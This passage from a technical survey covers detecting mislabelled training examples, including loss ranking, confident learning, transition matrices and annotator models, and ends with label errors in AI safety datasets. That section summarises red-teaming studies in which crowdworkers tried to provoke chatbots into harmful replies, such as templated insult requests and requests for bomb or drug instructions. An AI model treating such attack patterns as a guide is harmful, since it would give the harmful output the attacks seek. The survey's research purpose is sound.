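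Small-loss selection can permanently exclude a rare class. If the method discards a fifth of the examples and the rare class makes up less than a fifth of the labels, it can discard the whole class. The network then gets no examples that would teach it the class, so their losses stay high and the method keeps discarding them.

The overall accuracies on DermaMNIST, averaged over the last five epochs, give little hint of this:

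| Method | 20% noise | 50% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.0% | 55.4% |
| Co-teaching | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| DivideMix | 66.7% | 66.9% |

At 50% noise, Co-teaching appears to help, but it was still worse than ordinary training in most classes other than the largest.

The noise in this experiment was instance-dependent, because a separate network generated the wrong labels from classes it scored as plausible for each picture. The result is therefore good evidence about rare classes, but the experiment did not directly test class-dependent errors.

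The benchmark also includes real errors from DRTiD, a set of eye photographs that community health workers graded for diabetic damage and experts later regraded. Co-teaching ended at 38.3% accuracy, compared with 46.4% for ordinary training, and failed completely on the last two of the five grades. If the grades run in order of severity, those two cover the patients who most need treatment.

On Clothing1M, where most label errors are between similar garments, Arazo and colleagues report just over 71% accuracy for their beta-mixture method, compared with just over 69% for ordinary training and 72.2% for the best result they knew of. On CIFAR-10 with 80% random label noise, the same method was about 60 points more accurate than ordinary training at the end of training.

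Class-dependent errors may not be the only reason for the small gain. Arazo and colleagues started from a pretrained network and found that it fit many wrong labels after a single epoch of fine-tuning. They attribute this to both the structure of the errors and the low learning rate, and suspect their settings were not the best.

### Ranking within each observed label

One remedy is to compare losses only among examples with the same observed label, "safe" or "unsafe". Gui and colleagues prove that if each diagonal entry of the transition matrix is the largest in its row and in its column, then at the noisy optimum every correctly labelled example has a lower loss than every mislabelled one with the same observed label.

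The proof follows from the formula for the loss. Among examples labelled j, the correctly labelled ones have loss −ln T_jj and those whose true class is i have loss −ln T_ij, so the correct ones have lower loss if T_jj is the largest entry in its column. The condition on the rows ensures that the model's most probable class is the true one.

With two classes, the column condition means that the two error rates add up to less than 1, which Zhu and colleagues also require. Ranking within labels can therefore work even when one class has a very high error rate. If the annotators missed 60% of the unsafe items, the missed items would have a loss of 0.51 and the correct "unsafe" labels 0.92. Ranking all the items together would make the correct "unsafe" labels look more suspect than the missed items. Among the items labelled "safe", though, the missed items would still rank above the correct ones,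 which have a loss of 0.01.

A real model never reaches the noisy optimum exactly. Gui and colleagues show that the order still holds if no predicted probability is off by more than half the difference between T_jj and T_ij. In the original example, this limit is (0.99 − 0.30)/2, or about 0.34. A model that predicts only label frequencies gives "safe" a probability of 0.92 for an unsafe item when it should give 0.30, which is far outside the limit. All the "safe" labels then have the same loss, and ranking within them is no better than chance. The remedy stops the detector from flagging the whole rare class, but it can't find errors before the model has learned the content.

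Gui and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 40% errors in five classes, such as trucks labelled as cars, and none in the other five. They ranked examples by average loss over training and kept the lowest-loss 80% or so, to match the number of correct labels. With a single ranking, 92.0% of the kept labels were correct, and ranking each class separately raised this to 95.0%. The improvement is larger for someone who wants a list of errors. By these figures, wrong labels made up about 68% of the discarded examples with a single ranking and about 80% with separate ones. When every class had the same error rate, separate rankings raised the share of kept labels that were correct by less than 0.6 percentage points.

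Choosing how many examples to discard from each class requires an error rate for each observed label. Gui and colleagues assume these rates are known. They also keep the class proportions of the selected data close to the true ones, which can discard many correct labels. In the safe/unsafe example, their default settings would discard about 1,700 "safe" labels to remove 300 errors.

Small classes are also harder to learn well enough for ranking by loss to work. When Gui and colleagues trained on a quarter of the data in another experiment, with 40% symmetric noise, the share of correct labels among the selected examples fell from 95.5% to 90.8%.

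### Separate mixtures and class prototypes

Another option is to fit a separate mixture model to the losses for each observed label. At the noisy optimum, the "safe" labels have losses of 0.01 and 1.20, and the "unsafe" labels have losses of 0.36 and 4.61. Each set has two groups, so a two-component mixture can separate the correct labels from the wrong ones.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Class Prototype-based Cleaner for Label Noise Learning*, give evidence that classes need different treatment. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 with 90% symmetric noise. After the warm-up, the losses of clean examples in 54% of the classes had a significantly different distribution from those of clean examples in the whole dataset. The noise was the same for every class, so the cause is that some classes are harder to learn, not that their error rates differ.

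However, Huang and colleagues reject fitting a separate mixture to each class, because some classes may contain no errors. If the annotators never labelled a safe example "unsafe", a mixture fitted to the "unsafe" class would still flag its harder examples as errors. This problem arises in a common CIFAR-10 test, in which only some classes contain errors. Small classes also provide few losses to fit. The example has 790 "unsafe" labels, but a dataset that divides them among ten kinds of harm might have only a few dozen of each.

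Another option is to group examples by content, using features from a pretrained model, and fit a mixture within each cluster. If the clusters match the true classes, the missed items fall in the same cluster as the unsafe examples they resemble. That cluster contains 700 correct labels with a loss of 0.36 and 300 missed items with a loss of 1.20. But if the model has learned only label frequencies, the correct labels in that cluster have a loss of 2.54 and the missed items 0.08, so the mixture would flag the 700 correct labels and keep the 300 errors. The method also fails once annotators miss more than half of the unsafe items, whereas ranking within labels can still work.

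Huang and colleagues combine losses with content in a different way. They add a prototype to DivideMix for each class, which is a vector meant to represent a typical member. In each epoch, the method:

1. Fits one Gaussian mixture to all the losses and splits the dataset into probably clean and probably mislabelled examples.
2. Converts each picture's features into a short vector and trains these vectors and the prototypes together. Probably clean pictures move towards the prototype of their label and away from the others. Probably mislabelled ones move away from the prototype of their label.
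3. Finds the probably mislabelled pictures for which the network makes a confident prediction, and moves them towards the prototype of the predicted class.
4. Splits the dataset again, by how closely each picture matches the prototype of its label.

After an initial period, the network trains on the split from step 4. The method doesn't divide each class into two groups, so it doesn't assume that every class contains errors. Huang and colleagues report higher accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Clothing1M and WebVision.

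The prototypes still learn from the first split, which treats all classes alike. If that split rejects every example of a rare class, step 2 only pushes those examples away from their own prototype. Step 3 can't help until the network predicts the class with confidence, which is unlikely when it hasn't trained on any labelled examples of that class. The method should therefore work better when the first split is somewhat biased against a class than when it rejects the class completely.

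### DivideMix's confidence penalty

Class-dependent errors are easy to learn, so a network soon predicts them with confidence. For this kind of noise, DivideMix penalises confident predictions during the warm-up by subtracting the entropy of the prediction from the training loss, so the loss is lower when the network spreads its probability over several classes.

In the safe/unsafe example, we can calculate what the penalty does by finding the probabilities that minimise the combined loss for each class. If the penalty has the same weight as the cross-entropy, the losses against the observed labels become:

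| Group | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "safe" labels | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Correct "unsafe" labels | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Missed unsafe items | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| False alarms | 4.61 | 1.49 |

The groups are more evenly spaced and the false alarms are less extreme, so the losses should be easier to fit with Gaussians. But the gap in loss between correct "unsafe" labels and missed unsafe items shrinks from 0.85 to 0.41. If the losses within each group vary as much as before, these dangerous errors are harder to separate.

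The penalty may also slow the learning of rare classes. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* argues that it delays confident predictions for these classes, which worsens the early effect of class imbalance. The paper proposes a modified DivideMix that replaces the penalty with label smoothing, which trains the model towards a probability slightly below 1 for the observed label. This version also adds a noise-resistant term to the loss and uses a different selection threshold for each class.

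On three medical datasets with real errors, these changes raised DivideMix's final accuracy by 9 to 14 points, although ordinary training still did better on two of them. Because all three changes were made together, the results don't show how much harm the penalty had done. The printed formula for the thresholds also appears to give the largest class the threshold meant for the smallest, so it is worth checking before reimplementing them.

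### Confident learning and its thresholds

Confident learning also sets a separate threshold for each class, but it derives the thresholds from the model's predictions:

1. Train several models so that each example gets a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over all examples with that observed label. This average is the threshold for the class.
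3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold, and take the most probable one as the likely true class.
4. Flag the example if that class differs from the observed label.

At the noisy optimum of the safe/unsafe example, the threshold is 0.62 for "unsafe" and 0.97 for "safe". The model gives an unsafe item mislabelled "safe" a probability of 0.70 for "unsafe" and 0.30 for "safe". Only "unsafe" reaches its threshold, so the method flags the item. A fixed threshold of 0.9 for both classes would have flagged none of the 300 mislabelled items.

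The thresholds also adapt to higher error rates. If the annotators missed 60% of the unsafe items, the model would give "unsafe" a probability of only 0.40 for an unsafe item, but the threshold would fall to 0.33. The method would still find the missed items, even though the model would give "safe" a higher probability.

The thresholds don't help if the model has learned only label frequencies. Every item then has the same two probabilities, which equal the two thresholds. The method treats "safe" as the likely class for every item and flags all 790 "unsafe" labels, as a detector based on early losses does.

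Using averages as thresholds can also make the method too strict. Real predictions for unsafe items would scatter around 0.70, and the method would not flag items that scored below 0.62. If there were no false alarms to lower the average, the threshold would be 0.70, and about half of the missed unsafe items would fall below it. This may help explain why confident learning has low recall on PneumoniaMNIST's chest X-rays.

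### Estimating the transition matrix

If the transition matrix is known, it can show which labels deserve suspicion even when the content of an item is unclear. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an item x with observed label j has true class i is

P(i | x, j) = P(i | x) × T_ij / Σ_k [P(k | x) × T_kj]

Here P(i | x) is the probability of the true class given the content alone. Suppose an item is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A "safe" label is then wrong with probability 0.5 × 0.30 / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.99), or 23%. An "unsafe" label is wrong with probability 1.4%, because the annotators rarely raise false alarms. An ordinary loss computed from P(i | x) would be 0.69 in both cases.

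To learn P(i | x) from noisy data, one can multiply a network's predicted probabilities for the true classes by the transition matrix before comparing the result with the observed label. Estimating the matrix without verified labels is the hard part.

The standard way to estimate the matrix uses anchor points, which are examples that certainly belong to one class. An item that is certainly unsafe is labelled "unsafe" with probability 0.70 and "safe" with probability 0.30. These two probabilities form the matrix's row for unsafe items. In practice, the method trains a network on the observed labels, finds the item with the highest predicted probability of "unsafe", and uses the network's predicted probabilities for that item as the row.

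de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, point out that the estimate then depends on the network's probabilities for a single item. If the network is overconfident and gives that item 0.95, the method concludes that annotators miss 5% of unsafe items rather than 30%. More data may help very little. In the worst case, the error of a predicted probability shrinks in proportion to n^(−a/(2a + d)), where n is the number of examples, d the number of features and a a measure of how smoothly the probabilities vary. With a = 1 and d = 10, halving the error takes about 4,000 times as much data.

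de Juan and colleagues avoid this by counting labels in a group of examples. For the class "unsafe", their simpler algorithm works as follows:

1. Split the dataset into two halves.
2. On one half, train a classifier to score how likely an item is to have the label "unsafe".
3. Sort the other half by this score and consider every group made up of the top-scoring items, down to a minimum size.
4. Choose the group with the largest share of "unsafe" labels.
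5. Use the shares of "safe" and "unsafe" labels in that group as the row of the matrix.

The classifier only has to rank items well, so its probabilities needn't be accurate. In experiments on images of letters and digits, the estimate's error kept falling as the dataset grew, while the anchor-point method's error levelled off.

de Juan and colleagues also prove a limit on the error. It depends on how many items are in the group, how many of them belong to another class, and how far T_jj exceeds the other entries in its column. This last requirement is the same column condition that makes ranking within labels work.

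The estimate can still be rough for a rare class. The experiments used a minimum group size of n/200, which would be 50 items for the dataset of 10,000. Even if all 50 were unsafe, chance alone would give the estimated miss rate a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. The proven limit is much looser, at about 38 points with 95% confidence. A larger group would reduce the sampling error but might include safe items. de Juan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work poorly when classes differ greatly in size, and it has to solve a separate problem for each class.

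Using an estimated matrix can also lower accuracy when errors don't depend on the class alone. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* tested T-Revision and VolMinNet, two older methods that estimate the matrix during training. On DermaMNIST with 50% instance-dependent noise, T-Revision ended at 17.6% accuracy and VolMinNet at 38.1%, compared with 55.4% for ordinary training.

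## When errors depend on the example or the annotator

A correction for each class treats all examples in that class alike. This isn't enough when annotators mostly mislabel ambiguous examples, because those are also hard for a network to learn and can have high losses even with correct labels. It also isn't enough when an annotator follows a wrong rule, such as marking as harmful every post that mentions a slur, because the network can learn the rule and the wrong labels then have low losses.

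### Hard examples with correct labels

In *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the CIFAR-10N label set with a 40.2% error rate and averaged each picture's loss over the first 30 epochs. Some pictures of dogs correctly labelled "dog" had losses as high as pictures of cats labelled "dog". A loss threshold low enough to exclude the cats would also exclude these dogs.

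The trend in the network's predictions still differed. For the hard dogs, the probability of "dog" stayed low but rose faster than that of any other class. For the mislabelled cats, "cat" rose slightly faster than "dog". Confidence Tracking uses this difference:

1. After each epoch, take the probability of the observed label and subtract the probability of each other class in turn.
2. Apply the Mann–Kendall test to each of these gaps. The test compares every pair of epochs and counts how often the later value is higher.
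3. Accept the label as probably correct if every gap has a significant upward trend.

With 30 readings and a significance level of 1%, a gap must rise in about 65% of the pairs of readings to pass. The size of the rise doesn't matter, so an example that the model learns slowly can pass.

Pan and colleagues add the examples accepted by this test to those accepted by another method. These are their results for a Gaussian mixture on CIFAR-100, where precision and recall refer to the clean labels kept:

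| Noise | Mixture alone: precision / recall | With Confidence Tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 50% | 99.0% / 69.5% | 98.3% / 79.6% |
| Class-dependent, 40% | 98.6% / 63.8% | 96.5% / 82.1% |
| Human, 40% | 89.5% / 72.8% | 87.0% / 84.6% |

If the rejected examples are used as a list of errors, the human-noise row implies that about 68% of the list was mislabelled with the mixture alone, compared with 78% after adding the test. The share of all wrong labels that made the list fell from about 87% to 81%. Test accuracy rose from 60.2% to 62.7%. Adding the test to AUM, which already uses the whole course of training, had much less effect, raising recall of clean labels by only one point on the human labels.

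The trend is informative only while clean examples dominate the gradients. Once mislabelled examples dominate, the test would accept wrong labels, according to an appendix to *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*. Removing most of the mislabelled examples during training delays this.

*Late Stopping* (2023) also warns that large loss does not separate mislabelled examples from hard but correctly labelled ones. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) tested whether high-loss examples were mislabelled in data used to align language models. It ranked examples by validation loss and found that the difficult ones hurt performance, but flipping the labels of the most difficult 40% did not help. With only two possible labels, flipping a group corrects more labels than it spoils only if over half of them were wrong. The lack of improvement therefore suggests that most of the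 difficult examples had correct labels, though a sizeable minority could still have been wrong.

### How human errors differ from artificial ones

*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) introduced CIFAR-10N, for which three workers labelled each of the 50,000 training pictures. About 18% of the individual labels were wrong, and a majority vote reduced this to 9.0%. Another version uses a wrong label whenever at least one worker gave one, which raises the error rate to 40.2%. It therefore contains more errors on difficult pictures than ordinary annotation would produce.

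Wei and colleagues tested whether the errors depended on class alone. They split each class into five groups of similar-looking pictures and counted the wrong labels in each group. They repeated the count with artificial errors generated from the same transition matrix. The human error rates varied far more between groups than the artificial ones did (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶).

The same comparison shows how much the difference matters for training. These are test accuracies on CIFAR-10 with the 40.2% version, where the artificial errors again follow the human transition matrix:

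| Method | Human errors | Artificial errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| Loss correction with a transition matrix | 79.8% | 86.9% |
| Co-teaching+ | 83.3% | 85.9% |
| DivideMix | 92.6% | 92.9% |

Synthetic errors with the same transition matrix as the human errors didn't have the same effect on ordinary training. Networks also memorised the human errors more readily, probably because the workers' wrong labels suited misleading pictures. But DivideMix did almost equally well on both kinds of error.

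For CIFAR-100N, one worker labelled each picture, and 40.2% of the labels differed from the originals. On this dataset, ordinary training was only 1.2 points less accurate with human errors than with artificial ones. Some of the "errors" are also debatable. Several pictures show a man holding a flatfish. The original dataset labels these pictures "flatfish", while the workers tended to label them "man". A high loss on "man" would reflect a choice between two objects in the picture rather than a mistake.

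### Damaged pictures and attractor classes

Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, produce instance-dependent errors with a known cause. They damage each picture, for example by blurring it, and have four image models classify the result. One model, chosen at random for each picture, supplies the training label. A network then trains on these labels, paired with either the original or the damaged pictures.

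They compare this with an older benchmark, PL-IDN, in which imperfect models label undamaged pictures. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10 after training on the original pictures:

| Source of the errors | Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL-IDN, low noise | 10.8% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 69.2% |
| Mild frost | 10.1% | 85.0% | 86.8% | 71.9% |
| PL-IDN, high noise | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
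| Moderate pixel noise | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
| Severe loss of contrast | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |

At about the same noise rate, Co-teaching was slightly better than ordinary training on PL-IDN and about 16 points worse on the damaged-picture labels. DivideMix is harder to judge because the version tested here may have been weak. It trailed ordinary training by 15 points even at 10.8% noise, although its original paper reports 94.4% accuracy at a stated 50% symmetric noise.

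Islam and colleagues trace the failures to "attractor" classes, whose labels are wrongly given to examples from many other classes. With moderate pixel noise, the share of pictures labelled "frog" rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the pictures with that label were frogs. If all ten classes started at the same size, "frog" would make up about 32% of the labels and account for half of the errors. A network that had learned only the label frequencies would have a loss of 1.14 on a "frog" label and an average loss of 2.58 on other labels. Small-loss selection would therefore favour the "frog" labels, even though three quarters of them are wrong.

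Islam and colleagues also argue that the wrong labels are easy to learn because they fit the damaged pictures. That can't be the whole explanation for pixel noise, because Co-teaching did about as badly on the original pictures (44.9%) as on the damaged ones (44.7%). This fit may matter more for severe loss of contrast, where accuracy fell from 42.8% to 22.1% when the network trained on the damaged pictures instead of the originals. A different set of voting models could produce different attractor classes, and the training experiments cover only CIFAR-10.

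Someone can also deliberately choose wrong labels that networks fit before the correct ones. *BadLabel* describes such an attack, which is not meant to model ordinary annotators. Its algorithm trains a network on clean labels for 120 epochs, using the network's outputs throughout to score how plausible each class is for each picture. It then picks the pictures whose least plausible class scores lowest and gives them that class as their label. These pictures tend to lie far from the class boundaries and form clusters that share a wrong label, so a new network can learn each cluster as a pattern.

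### An annotator with a consistent rule

An annotator can create a learnable pattern without meaning to. Suppose a project's rules say that a post quoting a slur to report abuse is safe. Annotators A and B wrongly mark a random 10% of such posts as harmful. Annotator C marks every such post as harmful.

Suppose first that each post gets a label from only one annotator, and that the model doesn't know which. Once it has learned how often these posts are labelled "harmful", the losses depend on how many of them C labelled:

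| Share labelled by C | Loss of a wrong "harmful" label | Loss of a correct "safe" label |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 60% | 0.45 | 1.02 |
| All | 0.00 | none left |

Once C labels more than about 44% of these posts, the wrong labels have the lower loss. A detector would then flag the correct labels from A and B.

The pattern becomes visible when the dataset records who labelled each post. If the project assigned posts at random, A and B mark about 10% of the slur reports as harmful and C marks all of them. Without random assignment, C might have received worse posts. Even with random assignment, the comparison shows only that C applies a different rule, and someone still has to decide which rule is right.

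Another approach is to look for training examples that cause mistakes on examples with known labels. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) estimates how much each training example raises or lowers the loss on a given test example. The ten most harmful training examples all had deliberately flipped labels for one misclassified handwritten digit, but only three of the ten did for one chest X-ray. The paper calls the chest X-ray result significant because only 20% of the training labels were flipped. However, ten training examples chosen at random would include at least three flipped labels about a third of the time.

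### Repeated labels and the Dawid–Skene model

When several annotators label the same posts, their agreement gives information about each annotator. Dawid and Skene published the classic model for this in 1979. *Understanding the Essence* (2025) credits them as the first to describe each annotator's expertise with a confusion matrix, which is a transition matrix for one person.

The model assumes that annotators err independently once the true class is fixed. If p_k is the share of items in class k and π_j(k, l) is the probability that annotator j gives label l to an item of that class, then

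P(true class k | labels) ∝ p_k × Π_j π_j(k, l_j)

Here l_j is the label from annotator j, and Π_j is the product over annotators. Expectation-maximisation starts from the majority vote and estimates the class shares and confusion matrices without true labels.

Take 1,000 posts, of which 200 are harmful and 800 are safe. Half of the safe posts mention a slur. A and B are each right 90% of the time on both classes. C recognises every harmful post but also marks every safe post with a slur as harmful. In this example, all three annotators label every post, and the expected results are:

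| A and B | C | Posts | Truly harmful | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both "harmful" | "harmful" | 166 | 162 | harmful | 0.98 |
| Disagree | "harmful" | 108 | 36 | harmful | 0.33 |
| Both "safe" | "harmful" | 326 | 2 | safe | 0.01 |
| Both "harmful" | "safe" | 4 | 0 | harmful | 0 |
| Disagree | "safe" | 72 | 0 | safe | 0 |
| Both "safe" | "safe" | 324 | 0 | safe | 0 |

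The majority vote mislabels 82 posts and the Dawid–Skene model mislabels 42. Most of the difference comes from the 108 posts on which A and B disagree and C says "harmful". The majority vote labels these posts "harmful", while the model labels them "safe" because 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.036 for "safe" is larger than 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.018 for "harmful". C's vote counts for less because C also labels half of the safe posts "harmful".

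The fitted matrix shows that C over-reports harm but not why. To find the reason, someone has to compare the safe posts that C marked "harmful" with those that C marked "safe", and notice the slurs. A dataset that stores only vote counts would also lose the information, because "two of three said harmful" covers both the 108 posts and the 4 on which A and B overruled C.

### Networks that model annotators

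The Dawid–Skene model ignores the content of the items. Annotator-aware networks use both the content and the annotators' labels. They apply the transition-matrix correction from the previous section, but with a separate confusion matrix for each annotator, to predict each annotator's answer.

Suppose the classifier gives a post mentioning a slur a 5% probability of being harmful. Under the confusion matrices from the example, the probability that A labels the post "harmful" is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14, and the probability that C does is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525. A "harmful" label then has a loss of 1.97 if it comes from A and 0.64 if it comes from C, and C's label pushes the classifier less towards predicting "harmful" during training.

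Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, add the difficulty of each item. In their simplest model, the probability of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

An annotator with ability 2 is right 88% of the time on an item of difficulty 0 and 27% of the time on one of difficulty 3. A wrong answer on a hard item is therefore weaker evidence about the annotator's ability. A more detailed version of the model adds separate abilities for each class and a confusion matrix. Wullschleger and colleagues use it to initialise an annotator-aware network, which then adjusts the abilities during training.

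Across six datasets, the models could usually estimate annotators' abilities without true labels, but they estimated the difficulty of items less reliably. Their inferred labels were the best on four of the six datasets, by small margins. For training a classifier, an existing network called AnnotMix had the best average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall), but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. No method significantly improved both F1 and calibration over training on majority votes. Wullschleger and colleagues did not tune the methods' settings, and tuning could change the ranking.

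Estimating confusion matrices also takes a lot of data. With ten classes, each matrix has 90 free entries, and the average CIFAR-10N worker labelled about 200 pictures. *Understanding the Essence* reduces the data needed by describing each annotator as a mixture of a few shared prototype matrices. Letting the matrix vary between examples requires even more data. In *Meta-learning Representations for Learning from Multiple Annotators* (2025), methods that did so were much less accurate than one with a fixed matrix for each annotator, which the paper attributes to limited data.

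None of this helps much when annotators share a mistake. If B adopted C's rule, the two would agree on every slur report, and the Dawid–Skene model could conclude that A was missing harmful posts. CIFAR-10N contains some shared errors. All three workers agreed on 60.27% of the pictures but were all correct on only 59.79%, so they gave the same wrong label to about 240 pictures. Independent errors spread evenly over the wrong classes would produce about three such cases. (Some of the 240 may be mistakes in the original CIFAR-10 labels.)

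Wullschleger and colleagues warn that a model of annotator ability may give low scores to people with valid minority views.

### Why a consistent error can look like a true pattern

Suppose annotators mark 80% of the posts that mention a slur as harmful. Zhu and colleagues give a formula that connects this figure with the true share of harmful posts:

observed share = (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate) × true share + false-alarm rate

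Several explanations fit equally well:

| True share of harmful posts | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 50% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 0% | 0% | 80% | 80% |

In all three, the two error rates add up to less than 1, as required. If the error rates can vary freely with the content, a larger dataset or a better network only makes the estimate of the 80% more precise. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes the transition matrix as "unidentifiable" under instance-dependent noise because different matrices can produce the same observed data.

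Further assumptions can narrow the possibilities. Cheng and colleagues assume that similar examples have similar transition matrices. This makes estimates more stable, but it doesn't rule out C's rule, because that rule treats all slur reports alike. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) lists other assumptions, such as a limit on the noise rate. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) proves that the matrix is identifiable if the part of the input that causes the errors can be recovered. In the example, that part is the slur, but the labels alone don't show whether the slur causes errors or is evidence of harm.

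Repeated labels help under stricter conditions. *InstanT* (2023) shows that three informative labels for an example are necessary and sufficient to identify its transition matrix. An annotator who gives the same answer regardless of the true class is not informative. Counting unknowns in the two-class Dawid–Skene model shows why three labels matter. Three annotators have six error rates, and the share of harmful posts is a seventh unknown. Their answers can form eight patterns, which give seven independent frequencies. With two annotators, there are five unknowns but only three independent frequencies.

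The annotators' errors must also be independent. In the related setting where each image has several labels, *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) proves that three noisy labels are not enough to identify the error rates of one if the other two are still dependent once its true value is known. Annotators who share a rule create a similar dependence.

Even with independent annotators, swapping the names of the two classes throughout the model and making accurate annotators usually wrong leaves the probabilities of the observed labels unchanged, so those labels alone can't show which version is right. Wullschleger and colleagues deal with this by starting from the majority vote, which in effect assumes that most annotators are usually right. That assumption fails for some classes in CIFAR-100N, where workers gave pictures of pine trees, shrews and streetcars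 one particular wrong label more often than the correct one. Without the original labels, those wrong labels would have looked correct.

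## Label errors in safety and red-team datasets

Datasets for training safety filters record whether a comment, prompt or conversation is harmful. Some were built without a definition of "harmful", and others derive the label from the answer to a different question, such as which of two replies is worse. Either kind can contain wrong labels even if every annotator answered carefully.

### How the Anthropic red-team labels arose

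Red teaming means trying to provoke an AI system into bad behaviour to find its weaknesses. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a public dataset of 38,961 such attempts on chatbots from the AI company Anthropic. The dataset's red team was 324 crowdworkers in the United States, about 50 of whom made around 80% of the attempts.

Each worker held a conversation, usually of one to four turns, and tried to make the chatbot say something harmful. This gave three kinds of judgement:

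1. At every turn, the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one.
2. At the end, the worker rated the success of their own attack from 0 ("not successful") to 4 ("very successful").
3. A preference model, which is a language model trained on choices like those in step 1, later gave each reply a harmlessness score. The dataset records the lowest score in each conversation.

People made the choices and gave the ratings, and a model produced the harmlessness scores. Attacks with high ratings tended to have low scores, but the correlation was imperfect. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined because they considered it complex and subjective.

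Users of the dataset have to derive a harmful/harmless label themselves, because none of these judgements is one. They usually set a threshold on the success rating, but they choose different thresholds. Ganguli and colleagues count ratings of 3 and 4 as successes in their own analysis of agreement. *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter, 2024) focuses on attacks rated 4, and its counts put 23% of all attacks in the successful group. A third study, described below, labels everything rated 2 or higher as harmful.

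To test the ratings, three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations and rated them on the same scale. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It was 0.32 for the original worker and the three reviewers together. It rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to "successful" and "unsuccessful", and to 0.55 when the original worker was left out.

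If 35% of the ratings were "successful", the share the workers reported for the whole dataset, a kappa of 0.49 means that two raters agreed on about 77% of conversations. They would agree on 54.5% by chance. If all the disagreement came from independent mistakes, each rater would be wrong about 13% of the time. But some of the disagreement may be legitimate, and the ratings don't show how much.

Annotators can agree more closely when the question is narrower. In *AURA* (2025), crowdworkers' kappa was 0.83 when they judged whether a query was harmful in a given situation, and 0.62 when they sorted the responses by safety and helpfulness.

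Ganguli and colleagues also found low-quality attacks. Some workers reused a template that asked for an insulting term that started with a given letter and referred to a given group, which let them finish more tasks per hour. Other attacks asked for instructions to build a bomb or make methamphetamine. A worker without the relevant expertise can't tell whether such instructions would work, so they may rate an attack as highly successful when the chatbot's answer sounds confident but is wrong.

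### Conversations labelled without a definition of harm

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audited Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which developers have used to train more than 200 models. For the "harmless" portion, workers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of each pair, without a definition of harm.

Chehbouni and colleagues grouped the workers' prompts into ten topics, such as theft, violence and racist language. They called one topic "irrelevant" because its prompts would not lead a model to say anything harmful. One worker asked whether time flows only forward, and another asked what the chatbot would write if it were eating alphabet soup. The dataset doesn't record severity, so these prompts count the same as questions about violent crimes.

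The audit also looked at the replies that workers had preferred as less harmful. Chehbouni and colleagues labelled about 4,200 of the 42,000 by hand:

| Type of preferred reply | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refuses for safety reasons or explains the harm | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: nonsense, repetition or failure to understand | 44.5% |
| Harmful: answers the request or expresses harmful opinions | 43.7% |

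The workers may have answered correctly every time, since the less harmful of two replies can still be harmful. The error arises when someone later reads "less harmful" as "harmless".

The size of that error depends on how the replies are judged. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), the language model GPT-4o-mini classified only 6.6% of the preferred replies in 49,388 pairs from the same dataset as unsafe. Those pairs may include milder conversations, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the standard for "unsafe" also differed.

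### Checking labels against similar texts

In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched for label errors in 11 datasets they built from five public collections. (This is a different group from the Zhu, Zhang and Ren cited earlier.) Seven of the datasets use Civil Comments, about two million online comments that people rated for toxicity and six narrower kinds of harm. Two use the Anthropic red-team and harmless data. The last two use BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, which contain questions to a chatbot, its answers, and safety labels.

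Their method doesn't use losses and doesn't train a model. It compares each label with the labels of similar texts:

1. Convert every text into a vector with a pretrained sentence encoder, which places texts with similar meanings close together.
2. Estimate the transition matrix from how often each text's label agrees with those of its two nearest neighbours.
3. Score each label by the cosine similarity between that label and the mix of labels among the text's neighbours.
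4. Rank the texts separately within each observed label and flag those with the lowest scores. The estimated matrix determines how many to flag.

Suppose a text labelled "safe" has ten neighbours, two labelled "safe" and eight labelled "unsafe". Its score is 2/√(2² + 8²), or 0.24. If the text were labelled "unsafe", its score would be 0.97.

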